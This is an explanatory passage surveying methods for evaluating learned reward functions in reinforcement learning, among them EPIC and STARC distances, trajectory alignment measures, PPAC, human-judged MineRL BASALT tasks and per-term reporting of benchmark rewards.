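A learned reward and its agent are usually trained together, so an agent's good behaviour may come from earlier versions of the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) therefore froze the finished reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues had already done this for a few Atari games.

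On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, without changing the number of labels. More training raised the first agent's return but lowered that of the new agents. At 8 million steps, most labelled clips showed fast running. The researchers suggest that the reward model therefore learned little about the clumsy movements with which every new agent starts.

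This test can expose a reward that works only for the agent it was trained alongside. But a script generated the labels, and success was measured by the benchmark return, so a reward that people would prefer could still fail the test.

### Distances between reward functions

Even a new agent's behaviour reveals only part of the reward. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on the learned reward still goes to A, so its return is perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* to argue for comparing reward functions directly, without training an agent. Their measure is called EPIC.

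EPIC first removes potential-based shaping, because it doesn't change which policies are best. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)]

where the average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping has raised the reward for arriving in s′, it has also lowered the reward for leaving s′, and the added terms cancel the two. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted versions of two rewards over a sample of moves, and converts it to a distance:

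distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale, zero point or shaping, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated maze in which a point must get around a wall to a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the benchmark reward and trained agents on the measured reward, both in that maze and in one with the wall in a different position. The distances below use moves made by a random policy unless noted.

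| Reward | Distance | Return, same maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preference labels | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned by imitation, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned by imitation, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02, or 0.40 with expert moves added | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Learned rewards with a small distance from the benchmark reward also led to good returns, even in the changed maze. The researchers designed another reward, Mirage, to get a misleadingly small distance. It equals the benchmark reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot, so the distance measured from its moves is tiny, but an agent trained on Mirage heads for the spot. Adding an expert's moves to the sample exposed the flaw, so the result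 depends on which moves the sample contains.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. The limit is

16 × K × (size of the reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

where K is at least 1 and grows when the sample of moves differs from what trained agents do. It is a loose guarantee. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100. A distance of 0.07 then guarantees only that the loss is at most 112 points, even with K at its smallest.

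A second weakness is that EPIC can give a small distance to rewards that lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses left or right at every step while a fair coin is tossed. One reward pays 1 for left and −1 for right, and the other does the reverse. Both also add 10 points for heads and subtract 10 for tails. The agent can't influence the coin, so it should always choose left under the first reward and right under the second. But the coin term dominates both rewards, so their correlation is 0.98 and the EPIC distance is only 0.10.

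*STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't always imply a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. The STARC distances it proposes first average each reward over the next states that the environment would actually produce, which removes the effect of chance outcomes such as a coin flip. They also remove shaping, rescale both rewards to the same size, and measure the distance between them. To use them, the researcher must know or estimate how the environment behaves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also criticizes EPIC's random averages, because they include moves unlike any in the learned reward's training data, where its values are unreliable.

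All of these distances need a reference reward, and if that is the benchmark reward, they inherit its flaws. Suppose that, after the adjustment for shaping, the part of the benchmark reward that people want and the part they don't want vary equally and independently over the sampled moves. A learned reward that captures exactly what people want then has a correlation of 0.71 with the benchmark reward and an EPIC distance of 0.38, while a reward that copies the benchmark gets a perfect 0. Gleave and colleagues propose fitting a reference reward to a very large set of human labels and comparing cheaper methods with that. Such a reference could reflect what people want, but someone would first have to check it by another method.

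### Two measures that disagree

Research on robots that work around people often uses simpler rewards, which are weighted sums of a few features such as a path's length and jerkiness. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) examines the two usual ways of grading such rewards. The first compares the learned weights with the user's true weights, usually by computing their alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights and equals 1 if they are proportional. The second finds the robot's best path under the learned weights and computes that path's reward under the user's true weights.

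Their example is a robot that drives along curves to a goal. The user weights path length and jerkiness equally, at 0.5 each. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, estimate B has 0.6 and 0.4, and both have an alignment of 0.98. These are the rewards of the resulting paths under the user's own weights:

| Weights used for planning | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | −5.84 | −3.39 |
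| Estimate A | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Estimate B | −6.36 | −3.39 |

Alignment can't distinguish A from B, although A is clearly better for the first goal. The reward of the path does distinguish them, but a researcher who tested only the first goal would choose A, even though B is perfect for the second. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that an alignment just below 1 is compatible with any loss of reward, and that a high reward in one setting guarantees nothing about the reward in another.

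They then measured how often this matters, using random weights on three tasks: driving among pedestrians, driving on a road and serving drinks with a robot arm. The correlation between alignment and reward averaged between 0.41 and 0.45. The correlation between rewards in different settings averaged 0.44 and 0.48 on the driving tasks and 0.80 on the arm task, so the second problem was much milder for the arm. They concede that these planning problems are simple.

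Benchmark return is a measure of the second kind, usually taken in a single setting. Testing in several settings would reduce the transfer problem, but both kinds of measure require the user's true reward, so they work only with simulated users or a stand-in such as the benchmark reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora mention a third kind, which measures how well the learned reward predicts which option a person chooses in pairs that weren't used in training. It needs neither the true reward nor the benchmark reward, but the result depends on which pairs the researcher picks.

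### Agreement with a ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025, also relies on people's choices. A person ranks examples of behaviour, and the candidate reward ranks the same examples by their total reward. Without ties, the coefficient is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four examples make six pairs. If the reward orders five of the pairs as the person does and reverses the sixth, the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A value of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means complete reversal. The calculation uses no agent training and no reference reward.

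Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that pairs of good and bad examples can't separate an excellent reward from a mediocre one. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) adds policies of intermediate quality. It uses preferred runs to estimate how valuable each action is to an expert. It then trains a policy to imitate rejected runs and repeatedly shifts that policy towards the actions the expert values, saving a copy at intervals. In theory, each copy is better than the one before.

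This gives a ranked list of policies. PPAC runs each policy, adds up its candidate reward, and compares the resulting order with the list using Spearman's rank correlation. With five policies, a reward that swaps the top two and gets the rest right scores 0.9.

Wang and colleagues tested the measures on five rewards for HalfCheetah, using 20 policies for PPAC. The bonus in the third and fourth rows is for keeping the robot's body at a certain height.

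| Candidate reward | STARC distance | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Benchmark reward with harmless shaping | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| With a small bonus for height | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| With a large bonus for height | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Random | 1.89 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC gave the intended order. The STARC distance for the shaped reward should have been zero in theory, so the estimate must have been poor. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gave four of the rewards the same mark, but the test was coarse. All the preferred runs came from one agent and all the rejected runs from another, so a reward only had to favour the better agent to get full marks. A person's ranking of ten agents of varying skill would have been a much finer test. The random reward should have scored near 0 because it is uninformative, but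 it apparently happened to rank the policies backwards.

PPAC is only partly independent of agent training and of a ground-truth reward, although Wang and colleagues present this independence as its main advantage. The method does train a series of policies, although by weighted imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and it has to run them in the environment. Its formula doesn't use a ground-truth reward, but it needs example runs, and in the HalfCheetah test no person chose between them. The preferred runs came from an agent trained on the benchmark reward until it scored about 12,000, and the rejected runs came from an earlier stage of the same training.

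PPAC therefore depends on the benchmark reward through its examples, and it counts every departure from that reward as an error. If people wanted the robot to hold its body at that height, the reward with the bonus would be better, but PPAC would still give it a lower score. PPAC could avoid this by using runs that people had chosen, but it assumes that all preferred runs come from a single expert who is optimal for the true reward. Ordinary preference labels don't meet this assumption, because the preferred clip in one pair can be worse than the rejected clip in another.

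### Tasks without a reward function

MineRL BASALT, a competition first held in 2021, uses tasks that have no reference reward. Its four tasks, set in the building game Minecraft, are finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen and building a village house. Entrants get a short written description of each task and recordings of people doing it. The pen, for example, has to stand next to a house in the village and contain at least two animals of the same kind, and the agent must not harm the village while building it.

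Human judges watch videos of two agents attempting the same task and choose the one that did better. A rating system called TrueSkill turns their choices into a score for each agent. It works like Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is:

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Here μ is an agent's estimated skill, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, β is how much luck affects a single comparison, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With the usual β of 4.17, an agent rated 29 should beat one rated 25 about 75% of the time if σ is 1 for both.

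This method directly tests whether an agent does what people intended, and an agent can't gain by collecting points that nobody cares about. Its main drawback is the time it takes. If one agent is better in 60% of comparisons, 100 judgements will typically put its share between 50% and 70%. Narrowing that range to between 55% and 65% takes about 400 judgements. At five minutes each, that is 33 hours for one pair of agents on one task, whereas a program can compute the benchmark return with no extra human time. This makes the method impractical for comparing, say, twenty versions of an algorithm.

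Judges also disagree, because the written task description leaves some trade-offs to them. They may differ on whether to forgive a broken fence if the animals are inside, or on how beautiful a waterfall is. The ratings are also relative, so the best of several bad agents gets a high rating unless the comparison includes human players. Like benchmark return, a rating depends on the training algorithm as well as the learned reward.

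### Reporting the benchmark's terms separately

A much easier improvement is to keep the benchmark but break up its score. Li and colleagues report how long each robot stayed up as well as its normalised score, and this changes how some of their results look. On the medium-replay recordings of Hopper, agents trained on the negated reward with an algorithm called PSPI scored 31.0, while agents that only imitated the recordings scored 26.7.

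The first group stayed up for all 1,000 steps and the second for an average of 345. Converted back to returns, their scores are about 989 and 849 points. Subtracting the survival bonus leaves almost only the reward for speed, which is −11 points for the first group and about 503 for the second. The first group scored higher even though its robots were standing still, while the second group's moved at about 1.5 m/s.

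Torque matters more on Ant. The agents in this table are invented, but the weights are the defaults of the current version, without the small contact cost:

| Agent | Speed | Motor strength | Steps before a fall | Speed points | Survival bonus | Control cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 m/s | 50% | no fall | 4,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 | 4,000 |
| B | 5 m/s | 80% | no fall | 5,000 | 1,000 | −2,560 | 3,440 |
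| C | 5 m/s | 50% | 700 | 3,500 | 700 | −700 | 3,500 |

By return alone, B and C look equally good, and both look worse than A. The separate reward terms show that C falls over, while B is faster than A and just as steady but uses more torque. Someone who trained B on labels from people who couldn't see torque would know right away that the torque penalty caused its lower return.

Readers can also apply their own weights. The Farama Foundation's example setting for the Go1 robot uses a control weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5. With that weight, the returns become 4,900 for A, 5,744 for B and 4,130 for C, and B moves from last place to first.

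The separate terms still cover only what the benchmark measures, so they would not show that a Walker2d hops on one leg or that an Ant runs on its back. Researchers can add measurements for these faults, such as the share of timesteps each foot spends on the ground or the angle of the torso, but only for faults they have already thought of.
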